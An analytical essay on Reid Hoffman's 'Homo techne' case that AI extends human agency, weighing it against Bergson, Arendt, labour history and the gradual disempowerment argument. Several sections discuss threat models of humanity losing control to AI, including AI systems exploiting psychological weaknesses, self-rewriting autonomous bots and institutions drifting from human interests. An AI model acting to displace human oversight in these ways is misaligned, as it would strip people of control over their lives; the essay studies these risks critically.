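# Reid Hoffman's "Homo techne" argument: AI as a continuation of human nature

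## What Hoffman claims and where he says it

The American entrepreneur and investor Reid Hoffman proposes the name "Homo techne" for the human species. It joins the Latin *homo*, "human being", to the Greek *techne*, "craft" or "skill", and Hoffman sets it beside the scientific name *Homo sapiens*, "wise human". He argues that making and using tools defines people at least as much as thinking does. He infers that artificial intelligence continues a history that runs from fire through the printing press to the smartphone, that it can give people more control over their lives, and that societies should help to shape it instead of banning or pausing it. Hoffman's contribution is to derive a policy for AI from the older idea of humans as a toolmaking species. The French philosopher Henri Bergson suggested the name *Homo faber* in 1911, as the computer scientist Moshe Vardi recalls in *Homo Ratiocinator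 (Reckoning Human)*.

### Hoffman's career and interests

Hoffman co-founded LinkedIn, the professional networking site, and before that was an early leader of the payments company PayPal. Fortune (2025) estimated his wealth at $2.6 billion. His ties to the AI industry are unusually close, and he lists them in *The Techo-Humanist Compass*, the introduction to his 2025 book *Superagency*. He was one of the first donors to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, when it began as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015. He led the first investment round in its for-profit partnership in 2019 and sat on OpenAI's board from that year until early 2023. He joined Microsoft's board in 2017, after the company bought LinkedIn. In 2022 he and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, started Inflection AI, which developed a conversational assistant called Pi. He has also backed other AI companies through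 the venture capital firm Greylock.

Some of these interests overlap. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, when Hoffman sat on both boards. He has also kept founding companies while publicly arguing for AI. Knowledge at Wharton notes that he launched Manas AI, which aims to speed up cancer drug development, on the day he came to the business school to talk about *Superagency*.

Critics have taken this record as a reason to discount him. In *Beware the tech overlord’s promise of ‘enlightenment’ through AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), a critic pointed to his early funding of OpenAI and likened one of his op-eds to a long advertisement. Hoffman raises much the same objection himself, that his optimism might be hype and that his investments give him a standing incentive to talk up AI's benefits and play down its dangers. He answers that this reverses cause and effect, since he invested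 in AI because he already believed it could do great good, and what he then saw from the inside strengthened that belief. He adds that wanting the technology to succeed gives him every reason to look out for its dangers.

That explains how a sincere optimist could end up with such a portfolio, but it does less to remove the worry, since someone who invests out of conviction can afterwards find it harder to see evidence against that conviction. Hoffman concedes that his career has "inevitably" shaped his outlook. His stake matters more for some claims than for others. Anyone can check his account of the car or the telephone against the historical record, but when he appeals to progress he has seen firsthand inside companies he funds, readers must rely mostly on his word.

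### How the wording changed

Hoffman's argument dates to the winter after ChatGPT's release. He published the essay *Technology Makes Us More Human* (2023), whose title is its thesis, on his website on January 28, and *The Atlantic* ran an excerpt the same month. *Impromptu* (2023), a book he wrote with GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, came out later that year. The book's tenth chapter, "Homo Techne", is a conversation between Hoffman and the model about the full essay.

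Hoffman calls technological innovation humanity's "defining feature". He grants that people are unusually intelligent, but argues that they are unique because they use that intelligence to build technologies that extend their mental, physical and social capacities. A species that only lived up to the name *Homo sapiens* would sit around thinking all day, he says, so "a more accurate name for us is Homo techne". This is the boldest version of his claim, because it ranks *Homo techne* above *Homo sapiens* as a description of humans. When GPT-4 offered a paraphrase saying that making and using tools is what truly separates humans from other animals, Hoffman replied that this was correct.

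On September 8, 2023, in a speech to graduates of the Bologna Business School, Hoffman (2023) repeated the sentence and added the explanation "humans as toolmakers and tool users". He also softened the lead-in. He now said that humanity is defined "not just" by its intelligence "but also" by the technologies people develop with it, which makes thinking part of the definition again.

Hoffman also made stronger versions of the claim in these years. In On Being's *AI, and What It Means to Be (More) Human*, an interview with the broadcaster Krista Tippett, he said the name means that "we are constituted by our technology", giving eyeglasses as an example. This differs from the claim in *Impromptu*, because people can make things, as a carpenter makes chairs, without those things becoming part of what they are. According to the Computer History Museum's *Humanity + AI*, an account of a talk he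 gave there, he believes the new name should replace *Homo sapiens*.

By May 2024, Hoffman had turned the comparison into a motto. Accepting an honorary doctorate in Perugia, he offered six maxims for the age of AI in *Humanity’s Hegelian Golden Braid* (Hoffman, 2024). The fifth is "We are homo techne — technology is what makes us human." He added that people become "more human" through the tools they create. He had already written in *Impromptu* that the people of 2060 will arguably be more human than those alive now.

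Hoffman shifts between two meanings of "more human". If toolmaking defines the species, then people with more tools are more human in the sense of being more typical of their kind. This follows from the definition, but it doesn't make them better people, since the makers of poison gas were toolmakers too. In Perugia, Hoffman also predicted that patient, responsive chatbots would make their users kinder, so that humanity could become "super humane". That would be a real gain, but it depends on how chatbots affect their users and doesn't follow from defining humans as toolmakers.

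Hoffman's most careful wording appeared in January 2025 in *Superagency*, which he wrote with Greg Beato. The phrase now takes up a single sentence of the introduction, where Hoffman refers readers back to *Impromptu* and says that "we're Homo techne at least as much as we're Homo sapiens". This allows that the two names may be equally apt, so he no longer has to show that toolmaking outranks thought. The weaker claim still supports his argument that humanism and technology belong together, which needs only the premise that technology is part of human nature. In conversation he has also used the stronger form, saying in Quartz's *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman on our AI future* that people are "better described as Homo tech than Homo sapiens". He seems to treat the phrase as a slogan whose strength varies with the occasion, and the fairest version to test is the one in *Superagency*.

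### The argument in six steps

Hoffman spreads his case over books, speeches and interviews. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. Making and using tools defines human beings.
2. Tools amplify human abilities, and they also reshape the people who make them.
3. People feared many past technologies at first, yet those technologies increased human agency overall.
4. AI is a tool of the same kind.
5. So AI, if people steer it well, will extend human agency.
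6. So people should take part in developing AI and steer it, and should not try to prohibit it.

Steps 1 and 2 are about human nature, step 3 is about history, steps 4 and 5 are about AI itself, and step 6 is a recommendation. Evidence for one group has little bearing on the others. For example, a prehistoric hand axe can support step 1 without affecting the case for step 4.

For step 2, Hoffman borrows a saying he credits to John Culkin and the media theorist Marshall McLuhan: people shape their tools, and their tools then shape them. Hoffman accepts that the saying leaves open whether the reshaping does any good, but he rejects the common view in his industry that technology has no values built in. In *Impromptu*, he writes that a car can serve as a weapon or a place to sleep, but its design favours effortless and powerful mobility above all, so its effects on the world differ from a bicycle's.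 Steering matters so much in the later steps because technology has values built in.

The argument depends most on step 4. In *Impromptu*, Hoffman describes GPT-4 as a prediction machine without consciousness that works best as a "co-pilot" under human judgment. In Bologna he called AI "a steam engine of the mind" and proposed that the letters stand for "amplification intelligence". But he also acknowledges in *Impromptu* that OpenAI and many others want to build machines that operate with complete autonomy. He adds that GPT-4 "is not that, at least not yet", which leaves open how later systems should be classified. In the introduction to *Superagency*, he asks what becomes of human agency once systems that people already call agents can replace people entirely. He answers that this prospect makes it more urgent to take part in developing those systems. That answer is about what to do, so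 it belongs to step 6, and it does not establish that a system able to replace its user is still a tool in the sense of step 4.

The condition in step 5, "if people steer it well", also comes from Hoffman. Near the end of *Impromptu*, he imagines a world, decades from now, in which AI has given everyone food, housing and entertainment, and people let it manage their diets, pick their homes and decide when, or whether, they have children. At his request, GPT-4 describes such a life in the style of Henry David Thoreau, who championed self-reliance, and the result is a protest against comfort without freedom. Hoffman agrees with the protest and writes that he would not consider such a world a win. He argues that people must demand more of themselves as machines reduce what they have to do.

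So Hoffman does not think that AI extends agency automatically. His scenario is awkward for his argument because nobody in it misuses anything, and people still lose control of their lives through a long run of convenient choices. He expects them to choose better because Homo techne has kept to the path of progress since early hominids such as Lucy, an australopithecine who lived about 3.2 million years ago. Here he uses step 1 to make a forecast, but a habit of making tools supports that forecast less than a habit of resisting convenience would.

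In step 6, Hoffman opposes bans and pauses, partly because he doubts that rival countries and companies could ever coordinate on one, but he does not oppose regulation as such. In *Impromptu* he writes of "the necessity of regulation", giving traffic lights and the building codes for bathrooms as examples, and argues that without any regulation there would be no progress. He objects there to pre-emptive bans on algorithms and to demands for error-free performance, which no existing system achieves.

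### Agency and the means of steering

The conclusion depends on the word "agency", which Hoffman defines in slightly different ways. In an October 2024 post, he described it as the ability "to make independent choices, act upon them, and exert influence over our lives". The introduction to *Superagency* has a shorter definition, the ability to make choices and exert influence on one's life, which omits "independent". That word can determine whether someone using AI has agency. A person who accepts an assistant's every suggestion about work, money and friends still makes choices, and may get more of what they want than before, but it is much less clear that those choices are independent. The longer definition fits Hoffman's own worries about dependence better.

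"Superagency" is Hoffman's term for what happens when a great many people gain new abilities from a technology at once, so that even those who never use it benefit. For example, a patient benefits when a doctor reaches a correct diagnosis with the help of an AI system. The central question of Hoffman and Beato's *Superagency* (2025) is whether people can keep controlling their lives and choosing their own futures as AI advances. Hoffman and Beato hope that widespread access to AI will produce this shared benefit.

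To steer in that direction, they propose a "techno-humanist compass", a rule of thumb that favours whatever broadly increases individual and collective agency. Hoffman contrasts it with a blueprint because a compass helps travellers correct their course without fixing the route in advance. He uses the image to answer the charge of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic whatever people want. The charge has some basis, since he also writes that if a technology can be created, humans will create it. He appears to think that people have little say over whether a technology arrives but a good deal over its form and who gets to use it.

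Hoffman's compass is an incomplete guide to decisions because individual and collective agency can conflict. He gives an example in *Impromptu*, where the services that connect a farmer without a bank account to customers and capital also empower ransomware gangs. A rule that favours more agency for everyone does not determine how much of the farmer's gain to give up to stop the gangs.

In practice Hoffman relies on "iterative deployment", OpenAI's name for its way of releasing products. Companies release AI systems to the public often, watch how people use them and correct the systems based on what they learn. Hoffman argues that taking smaller risks is itself a way of reducing risk, and that better regulation will come once many people have tried the technology. He makes the same argument in *Maxims for the AI Age*, an op-ed version of the Perugia speech published in The Geneva Observer.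 The method suits errors that show up early and that developers can undo.

### Doomers, gloomers, zoomers and bloomers

Hoffman sorts people in the AI debate into four camps. In Knowledge at Wharton's account, doomers think AI threatens human existence and want to stop it. Gloomers think job losses and the displacement of people are inevitable. Zoomers want to go ahead at full speed. Bloomers, among whom Hoffman counts himself, are cautious optimists who want to move ahead but slow down at times.

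Hoffman told Quartz why he is not a zoomer, his term for people who come close to believing that any new technology is good because it is new. He thinks that people can shape a technology in better and worse ways, and that its first versions are often not very good. It takes time to find the form that does the most good and the limits that keep it from hurting people. He also doesn't rule out the doomers' fear. The account of his talk at the Computer History Museum includes both the possibility that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of control over the future, and the possibility that only AI can solve problems such as pandemics and climate change.

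Hoffman has not always sounded ready to slow down. In Bologna he told the graduates that the answer "is not to slow down technology, but to accelerate it", and compared AI to the early car, saying that you invent the car first, then improve it, and then deal with traffic jams. A zoomer could have given the same advice. The difference between the two camps therefore depends on what would make a bloomer slow down, which the labels don't specify.

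The scheme also ties each forecast to a policy. It defines a doomer as someone who both fears extinction and wants to stop AI. That leaves no obvious place for someone who shares that fear but would accept further development under strict conditions, or for an optimist who would support a short pause.

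## Does a toolmaking nature show that AI extends human agency?

Three of the six steps in Hoffman's argument are philosophical claims: making and using tools defines human beings, tools amplify and reshape the people who make them, and AI is a tool of the same kind. Philosophers debated the first two long before ChatGPT, and Hoffman's versions differ from theirs in ways that limit what he can conclude about AI.

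### Bergson's Homo faber

Bergson based his name for the species on archaeology. In *Creative Evolution* he observes that people date the appearance of humans from the first weapons and tools. He recalls a quarrel over whether flints from the Moulin-Quignon quarry were hatchets or accidental fragments. Nobody doubted that hatchets would prove human intelligence. Bergson concludes that if people could set aside their pride and define the species by its one constant feature in history and prehistory, they would say *Homo faber*, not *Homo sapiens*.

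Hoffman makes nearly the same proposal as Bergson, but he contrasts toolmaking with thinking. He says a species that was merely *sapiens* would sit and think all day. Bergson defines intelligence itself as the ability to make artificial objects, especially "tools to make tools", and to vary them without limit. On this view, thinking began as part of making, so there was never a species that only thought to contrast with one that makes tools. Hoffman's wording in *Superagency*, which gives the names *Homo sapiens* and *Homo techne* equal weight, is closer to Bergson than his 2023 wording.

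Bergson also anticipated step 2. He writes that a manufactured tool acts back on its maker because every need it satisfies creates a new one, and the maker becomes "more and more free". But he thought that people change their tools faster than themselves, and that a century after the invention of the steam engine they were only beginning to feel its effects. If he was right, some of the largest effects of a technology appear long after its first users have given feedback, which is a problem for iterative deployment.

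Tool use in other animals weakens the claim, which Hoffman accepted in *Impromptu*, that toolmaking sets humans apart. Bergson knew that apes and elephants sometimes use artificial instruments, but he still held that only humans make tools for making other tools and keep varying them. Hoffman can adopt that narrower claim with little harm to his argument, since *Superagency* doesn't depend on human uniqueness. But the narrower claim creates a problem for step 4, because an AI system that writes software is a tool that makes tools. If that ability defines people, AI shares it and a hatchet doesn't, which is some reason to doubt that AI and hatchets belong in the same class.

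### Arendt on making and acting

The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1958), in *The Human Condition*, accused modern admirers of *Homo faber*, including Bergson, of confusing making with acting. She divides human activity into labour, work and action. Labour keeps the body alive. Work builds a lasting world of things, such as tables and houses. Action goes on directly between people, as when they found or maintain a political community, and depends on the fact that "men, not Man, live on the earth". In a passage reproduced on the website For Work / Against Work, she argues that someone who built a whole world alone would still be a maker, though more like a god than a human being, but that nobody can even imagine action without other people.

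Her distinction matters for Hoffman because much of the influence people have on their own lives depends on other people, such as employers, neighbours, courts and fellow voters. A tool that helps someone make more things doesn't automatically give that person more say. If every resident of a town had a brilliant AI assistant but the council no longer held public meetings, the residents would be less able to act, in her sense, even though they could make more than before.

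Hoffman has the beginnings of a reply in his Perugia speech. He praises "cathedral projects", vast joint efforts such as the Apollo programme, because they turn participants into a fellowship. He also calls for a network of accountability that joins government, companies, the press, universities and the public. Arendt would recognise the network as action. But Hoffman presents it as something people must build to keep AI on course, so he can't also count it as a benefit of AI's being a tool.

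Arendt rejects step 1. She argues that no list of human activities adds up to a human nature, and that people who moved to another planet and lived under wholly artificial conditions would still be human. But she accepts most of step 2, because she holds that the things people make constantly condition their makers. So one can believe that technology shapes people deeply without believing that it is their essence.

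Arendt's remarks on automation bear on step 4. A carpenter first decides to make a table, and the tools serve that purpose. She thought that in an automated factory the process runs by itself and designers start to fit the product to the machine, so it no longer makes sense to speak of means and ends as a toolmaker would. This claim was probably too strong for the factories of the 1950s, where managers still decided what to produce. It better describes a system that sets its own intermediate goals.

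### How much counts as technology

In Perugia, Hoffman called language "our greatest technological tool", counted symbols as tools too, and said that technology is "the thing that makes us us". He goes further in *The Techno-Humanist Compass*, describing face-to-face questioning as Socrates' "preferred technology" for passing on ideas.

This breadth has some merit. Like writing, language extends what a single mind can do, and each generation inherits and alters it. But if conversation is a technology, it is hard to find a human activity that isn't. If a critic argues that people are distinctive because they speak, worship, tell stories or make laws, Hoffman can classify each of these as technology, and then no discovery about human beings could count against his thesis. His contrast between *Homo techne* and *Homo sapiens* also disappears, because people do much of their thinking in words.

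The broad definition also undermines his policy conclusion. People invent laws to shape their world, so if language is a technology, a treaty that bans certain kinds of AI is one too. *Homo techne* then expresses its nature as fully by writing the treaty as by building the AI. If Hoffman limits technology to devices, his thesis becomes testable, but language becomes a strong rival candidate for humanity's defining feature. He therefore needs the broad definition to defend his claim about human nature, but that claim favours AI only under the narrow one.

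Hoffman's claim that every new technology has deepened what it means to be human has a similar problem. In *Impromptu*, he concedes that technologies have always amplified harmful emotions and behaviour too, as when scammers use deepfakes, and that these are "just as essentially human" as kindness. By that standard, a successful fraud also deepens what it means to be human. A technology that leaves people less able to choose and to influence their lives could count as evidence against him, and no definition of the species can rule that out.

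### From human nature to human agency

Even if toolmaking defines the species, a defining trait can still produce things that harm its bearers. Bergson himself described intelligence as the hazardous path in evolution and instinct as the safe one. The theorist Paul Virilio remarked that the invention of the ship was also the invention of the shipwreck, and Hoffman answers that it brought shipping civilisations as well. That is a fair reply about ships because people can compare their benefits with their harms. But the comparison would come out the same if shipbuilding were a recent activity with no roots in human nature.

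A separate problem is that "we" and "us" may be different people when Hoffman says that we shape our tools and our tools then shape us. A few engineers and investors may do the shaping, while the tools also reshape everyone else. Humanity as a whole can gain power while particular people lose control of their lives, as many workers did when earlier machines replaced them. Hoffman defines superagency as requiring the gains to spread widely, but a toolmaking nature doesn't ensure that they will, since humans would still be *Homo techne* if a single company owned every machine.

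Hoffman's inference also does not account for the difference between a tool and an agent. A hammer carries out a choice its user has already made, while an AI agent pursues a goal through many steps and makes some of the choices itself. Since agency in Hoffman's sense depends on making choices, the effect on the user's agency depends greatly on which choices the AI agent takes over.

An invented example shows the difference. A traveller plans a week's holiday with one of three aids.

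| Aid | Choices that stay with the traveller | Choices that pass to the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Paper map | Destination, dates, budget, hotel, route and every turn | None, though the mapmaker decided which roads to show |
| Satellite navigation | Destination, dates, budget, hotel, and whether to follow the suggested route | Usually the route and the turns |
| AI agent that picks and books the trip | The request, the spending limit, and whether to use an agent at all | Destination, dates, hotel and route |

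The traveller with the map has agency in Hoffman's full sense. Satellite navigation fits his thesis well because it takes over choices that few people care about and lets nervous drivers reach places they would otherwise avoid. The agent may book a better holiday than the traveller would have planned, and a very busy person might not get away at all without it. But the agent decides where they go. The traveller influences the result through the request but makes few of the "independent choices" in Hoffman's longer 2024 definition.

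Delegation isn't new, and human travel agents have booked holidays for generations. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely hand over decisions while keeping the means to change objectives, rules and authority. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. A traveller who wants sunshine and doesn't mind which town provides it loses nothing of value by letting an agent choose. This is a good defence of AI agents, but it holds only if the traveller can cancel or revise the plan and the agent serves the traveller's wishes rather than, say, a hotel chain's. An agent doesn't meet either condition merely because human beings built it.

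### The gradual disempowerment argument

The traveller's loss is small and easy to reverse. The strongest case against Hoffman concerns what happens when companies, governments and audiences all delegate in this way at once. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society without any AI system plotting to seize power. They build the case on six claims:

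1. Economies, cultures and states shape the future, and at present they serve human preferences fairly well. Nothing in their nature guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, for example, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
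3. If AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, much as governments that live on oil revenue do now.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful results, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively. It could, for instance, find better ways to exploit psychological weaknesses for attention.
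5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on changing laws and public opinion.
6. If all the systems drift away from human interests together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

The argument directly challenges Hoffman's step 4. Kulveit and colleagues accept that technological change has usually improved human welfare, but they attribute this to society's continued need for people. Earlier machines made people more productive or took over narrow tasks. The printing press changed how culture spread, but people still had to write and read. A calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to know what to calculate. AI could take over that judgment as well. If their explanation is right, Hoffman's examples of helpful technologies all come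 from a period in which institutions depended on human work, and more examples from that period would be little evidence of what happens once the dependence ends.

The main question is whether it will end. The argument depends on AI becoming a better and cheaper substitute for people in almost every role, and on competition punishing those who keep humans in charge anyway.

The most detailed reply is *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Its author grants that wages may disappear but points out that humans will still own capital. The income from AI labour would then go to human owners, and governments could tax whatever the AI systems earned for themselves. The author also doesn't see why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose control if truthful AI advisers were warning them.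 The author guesses that a world where AI does what people intend but everyone still loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

This is a serious objection to the sixth claim, but it doesn't help Hoffman much. By the post's own account, only a small fraction of people would own the capital that matters. If those few owners ran the world, Kulveit and colleagues would be wrong about humanity as a whole, but the outcome would still fail Hoffman's test of broadly shared agency. Taxing the owners to support everyone else might spread the income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would also give the state economic leverage over citizens who no longer fund it.

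*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* makes two further points that are more favorable to Hoffman's argument. Handing decisions to AI might increase people's effective control if the systems were more competent than humans and really shared human aims. A gradual problem also gives people time to understand it and respond, possibly with AI's help.

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), calls Kulveit and colleagues' argument technologically deterministic because it includes the feedback that makes matters worse but omits the feedback that would slow them down. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and he finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Kulveit and colleagues do expect some resistance, but they think that competitors will push aside those who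 resist, and that companies will use their growing wealth to win over governments and public opinion. Still, Jedlička identifies a real weakness, since they give reasons why opposition might fail without showing that it would. His objection supports Hoffman's belief that people can steer technology, but the opposition Jedlička expects would probably include demands for the bans and pauses that Hoffman rejects.

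*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, replies more briefly that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues don't dispute that elections may continue, but they doubt that votes would have much influence once AI systems drafted the laws, advised the politicians and ran the administration. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers a useful standard: dependence on AI amounts to permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost, for good, every realistic means of regaining their influence. That condition is demanding, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument makes it plausible only if AI has also weakened strikes, protests and the other means of pressure people use when voting fails.

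### Hoffman's answers

Hoffman's most general answer is that agency depends on design, since people can shape a technology well or badly, as he told Quartz. This is convincing in the traveller's case. An agent that offers three destinations and explains the differences leaves more of the decision to its user than one that returns a finished booking. The answer is less convincing against gradual disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues argue that society could drift away from human interests even if every AI system does exactly what its makers specified. Better products wouldn't by themselves make employers or governments continue to need people.

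Hoffman came closer to addressing the difference between tools and agents in a May 2023 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI* (Conversations with Tyler). He called autonomy "one of the lines that we have to cross carefully" and said that developers must be much more careful with autonomous systems than with co-pilots. He described the bots of that time as "more tools" than creatures. He also said that if someone released a bot that rewrote itself without supervision, people should capture or kill the bot that same day.

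So Hoffman already applies a different standard to autonomous systems, and his claim that AI extends agency is strongest for the co-pilots he had in mind. As safeguards, he also suggested that some person should own and answer for every AI system, and that society shouldn't necessarily grant autonomous bots legal rights. When Cowen asked who should pay if an AI system booked an unwanted, non-refundable trip to Hawaii, Hoffman replied that the provider should make sure the system never books without confirming, and should be accountable for that. Confirmation would let the traveller reject the proposed trip, though this is still less than being able to choose among several.

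Cowen doubted that the ownership rule would hold, because an owner can go bankrupt or die without a will, and a bot can come from abroad with no traceable origin. Hoffman agreed that a self-perpetuating bot was technically feasible and repeated that people should move into that area with care. Even a traceable owner might not be in control. Liability gives owners a reason to be careful, but if an AI system makes thousands of decisions faster than its owner can follow, the owner can pay for the damage without having directed any of it.

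The hardest case is still the one Hoffman raises in *Superagency*, of AI systems that can replace people entirely. The participation he recommends there means giving billions of people "equitable, hands-on access" to AI, so that they can experiment with it as they choose. This access would help with the problem of "we" by spreading skills and benefits beyond a few companies. It would do less about replacement, because a person can use AI every day and still have no influence over an employer that no longer needs workers.

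Hoffman's compass would be more useful here if it included measurements. Kulveit and colleagues propose several, including AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make. If these numbers rose, Hoffman could use them to choose where to check whether people could still take back the decisions they had handed to AI. The rise alone wouldn't prove that people were losing control, since they might be delegating gladly and keeping the power to stop.

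## The historical record and the case against pausing AI

Step 3 of Hoffman's argument is that people feared many technologies which went on to increase human agency. He gives his main examples in the introduction to *Superagency*. Fifteenth-century critics of the printing press warned that it would weaken the clergy and spread heresy and misinformation. Critics of the telephone thought that calls would replace visits and make friends too transparent to one another. In the car's early decades, some people complained that bachelors were saving for a Model T instead of marrying. In 1961 *Time* magazine reported that labour experts expected automation to create a growing class of "permanently unemployed". Hoffman answered in 2025 that US unemployment was lower than in 1961, and that computers and smartphones had made people more self-determining.

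Only some of these were false alarms. The critics of the printing press were largely right, since heresy did spread and the clergy did lose authority. Hoffman can call their fear mistaken only because he thinks the result was good on balance, as most people now would. In the 1961 forecast, experts expected permanent unemployment to grow unless business, unions and government intervened. A predicted harm like this can fail to occur because people acted on the warning, so Hoffman would have to show that nobody did before using the forecast against today's warnings.

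### The printing press

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* (2025), a public conversation about his book, Hoffman said that modern science and medicine depend on the printing press, but that it also brought nearly a century of religious war. He had made the same comparison a month earlier at the London School of Economics, where he called humans "historically bad at transitions" (LSE, 2024).

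The transition was very long. Gutenberg was printing by the mid-1450s, Martin Luther began his protest against the Church in 1517, and the Thirty Years' War ended in 1648, almost two centuries after the first printed Bibles. The Preamble's *The Next Enlightenment* describes William Tyndale, who translated the Bible into English. The authorities strangled him at the stake for it and burned his body, but they could no longer suppress the printed text, which gave his readers scripture in their own language.

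The press didn't cause the wars by itself. Henry VIII had his own reasons for breaking with Rome, and princes fought over territory as well as doctrine. But the press wasn't solely responsible for the benefits either, because modern science also needed universities, instruments and patrons. When Hoffman concludes that the press increased agency "overall", he also adds up the gains and losses of people who lived centuries apart, such as patients helped by the medicine of the 1950s and villagers whom soldiers drove out in the 1630s.

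Hoffman concludes that people should handle the next transition better. But he expects AI to change society "at a faster speed than anything else in history", as Wharton Magazine quotes him. If people coped badly with a change that took generations, a faster one gives them less time to learn from their mistakes.

### The power loom

The power loom is a harder case for Hoffman, because historians can trace the wages of the workers who lost out. Spinning machines had already transformed the British cotton industry when the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labour". The power loom came roughly a generation after those machines. One loom could produce more cotton than 10 to 20 weavers working by hand at home, Knowable Magazine reports, and the new factories created relatively few jobs. In two Lancashire towns, the earnings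 of handloom weavers' families halved in five years from 1814. Across the English cotton industry, handloom workers' average pay fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to less than 100 by 1820, according to the Indian news site The Wire. Adjusted for prices, their wages also more than halved.

Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) note in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, even as cotton textiles became one of the largest sectors of the British economy. They think the effects of automation in textiles probably changed Ricardo's mind about machinery. Economic historians still disagree about how wages moved across the whole economy then, so the weavers' experience can't be generalized to all British workers. But it does show that a technology can enrich a country while a large group of skilled people loses income for most of their working lives.

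Acemoglu and Johnson argue that automation raises wages only if new tasks make workers more productive or related industries hire enough extra people. Even then, wages are unlikely to rise if workers can't push for their share. This argument supports Hoffman's belief that people can steer a technology's effects, but it weakens his use of history, because earlier machines helped workers only where those conditions held, and AI might perform many of the new tasks itself.

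At the Council on Foreign Relations, Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy put Acemoglu's view to Hoffman and asked which institutions would spread the benefits. Hoffman replied that wealth was concentrated even before industry, when nobles ruled over peasants. He added that companies now build for billions of people, so Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and an Uber driver use the same iPhone. That is true of people as consumers, but handloom weavers could also buy cheap factory cloth and still lost out as producers. Similarly, owning an iPhone gives a driver no more say over fares.

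*Superagency* also asks readers to imagine an England in which the Luddites, the machine-breakers of the 1810s, got their way. The country falls behind its neighbours and misses the advantages of modern life, including workers' rights. But those rights came from workers organising and Parliament legislating, not from looms. The Luddites were also less hostile to machinery than the story implies. Origins' *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd* describes them as skilled technologists. Brian Merchant, whose history of the movement is discussed in The New Republic's *Tech Issues*, argues that they hated how employers used the technology against them. So England could in principle have had power looms on better terms for workers. In *The Future Encyclopedia of Luddism*, the legal scholar Miriam Cherry also imagines a Luddite victory, but her alternate history rejects technological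 determinism. Both stories have invented outcomes, so neither is evidence of what would have happened if the Luddites had won.

### A record kept by survivors

The historical record can include wars and lost wages but not human extinction, because no one would be left to record it. More examples can't fix this selection problem. Suppose 1,000 worlds each invent ten dangerous technologies, each with a one-in-ten chance of ending civilisation. About 349 worlds would survive all ten (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349). Historians in every surviving world could truthfully report that all ten warnings came to nothing, yet the eleventh technology would still have a one-in-ten chance of ending their civilisation. Their record would look the same if the danger had always been zero, so they can't tell from survival alone whether the danger was real.

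The problem affects only catastrophes that leave nobody to record them, and it gives no reason to think that AI is dangerous. People can tell from how a telephone works that it was never going to end the human race, without needing centuries of survival as evidence. They would have to judge AI in the same way, by examining what it can do and whether they can control it.

Hoffman's list has a milder selection effect. He chose technologies that became "mainstays of modern living", so the list omits leaded petrol and asbestos, which people welcomed at first and later restricted.

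In *The Accelerationists* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, the host asked Hoffman about the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. Hoffman answered that some Manhattan Project scientists had thought an atomic bomb would break the Earth's crust, and that scientists "are not always correct". His example unintentionally illustrates the selection problem, since nobody would be alive to cite it if the pessimists had been right. The better-known fear was that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and before testing one, physicists calculated that it wouldn't. That is a precedent for working out the worst outcome in advance, which fits poorly with Hoffman's preference for learning through deployment.

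Kirkus Reviews accused *Superagency* of oversimplified comparisons, hasty generalisations and false dichotomies. It cited a passage in which Hoffman and Beato compare rules for language models to laws against robbery, which reduce muggings without ending them. They are right that no law removes all risk, but a society that can tolerate some muggings may not survive even one AI failure of the worst kind. The charge of hasty generalisation is fair if Hoffman means his history to cover the risk of extinction, but less fair if he means only that new technologies tend to attract exaggerated fears, which his examples do support.

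### Why Hoffman opposes a pause

In March 2023, Bengio, Elon Musk and thousands of others called for a six-month pause in developing advanced AI. That September, Hoffman called the idea "foolish" and "anti-humanist" (Prakash, 2023, *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismisses calls to halt AI development*). He said that if people had refused to drive until cars had seat belts and crumple zones, his audience would have arrived by horse and carriage.

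Hoffman opposes pausing AI partly because he thinks restraint doesn't last. In *Superagency*, he argues that people form groups and compete, and he compares worldwide coordination to herding cats that are armed and worship different gods. On The Last Invention, he said that people had never all agreed to slow down over a danger of this kind, and that they had failed to do so even for climate change, where the physics is simpler. This overstates the historical case. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. That was an easier problem, because few companies made the chemicals and substitutes were being developed. Few companies can train the most powerful AI models either, but they expect far larger profits. So coordination on AI would be difficult, but history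 doesn't show that it is impossible.

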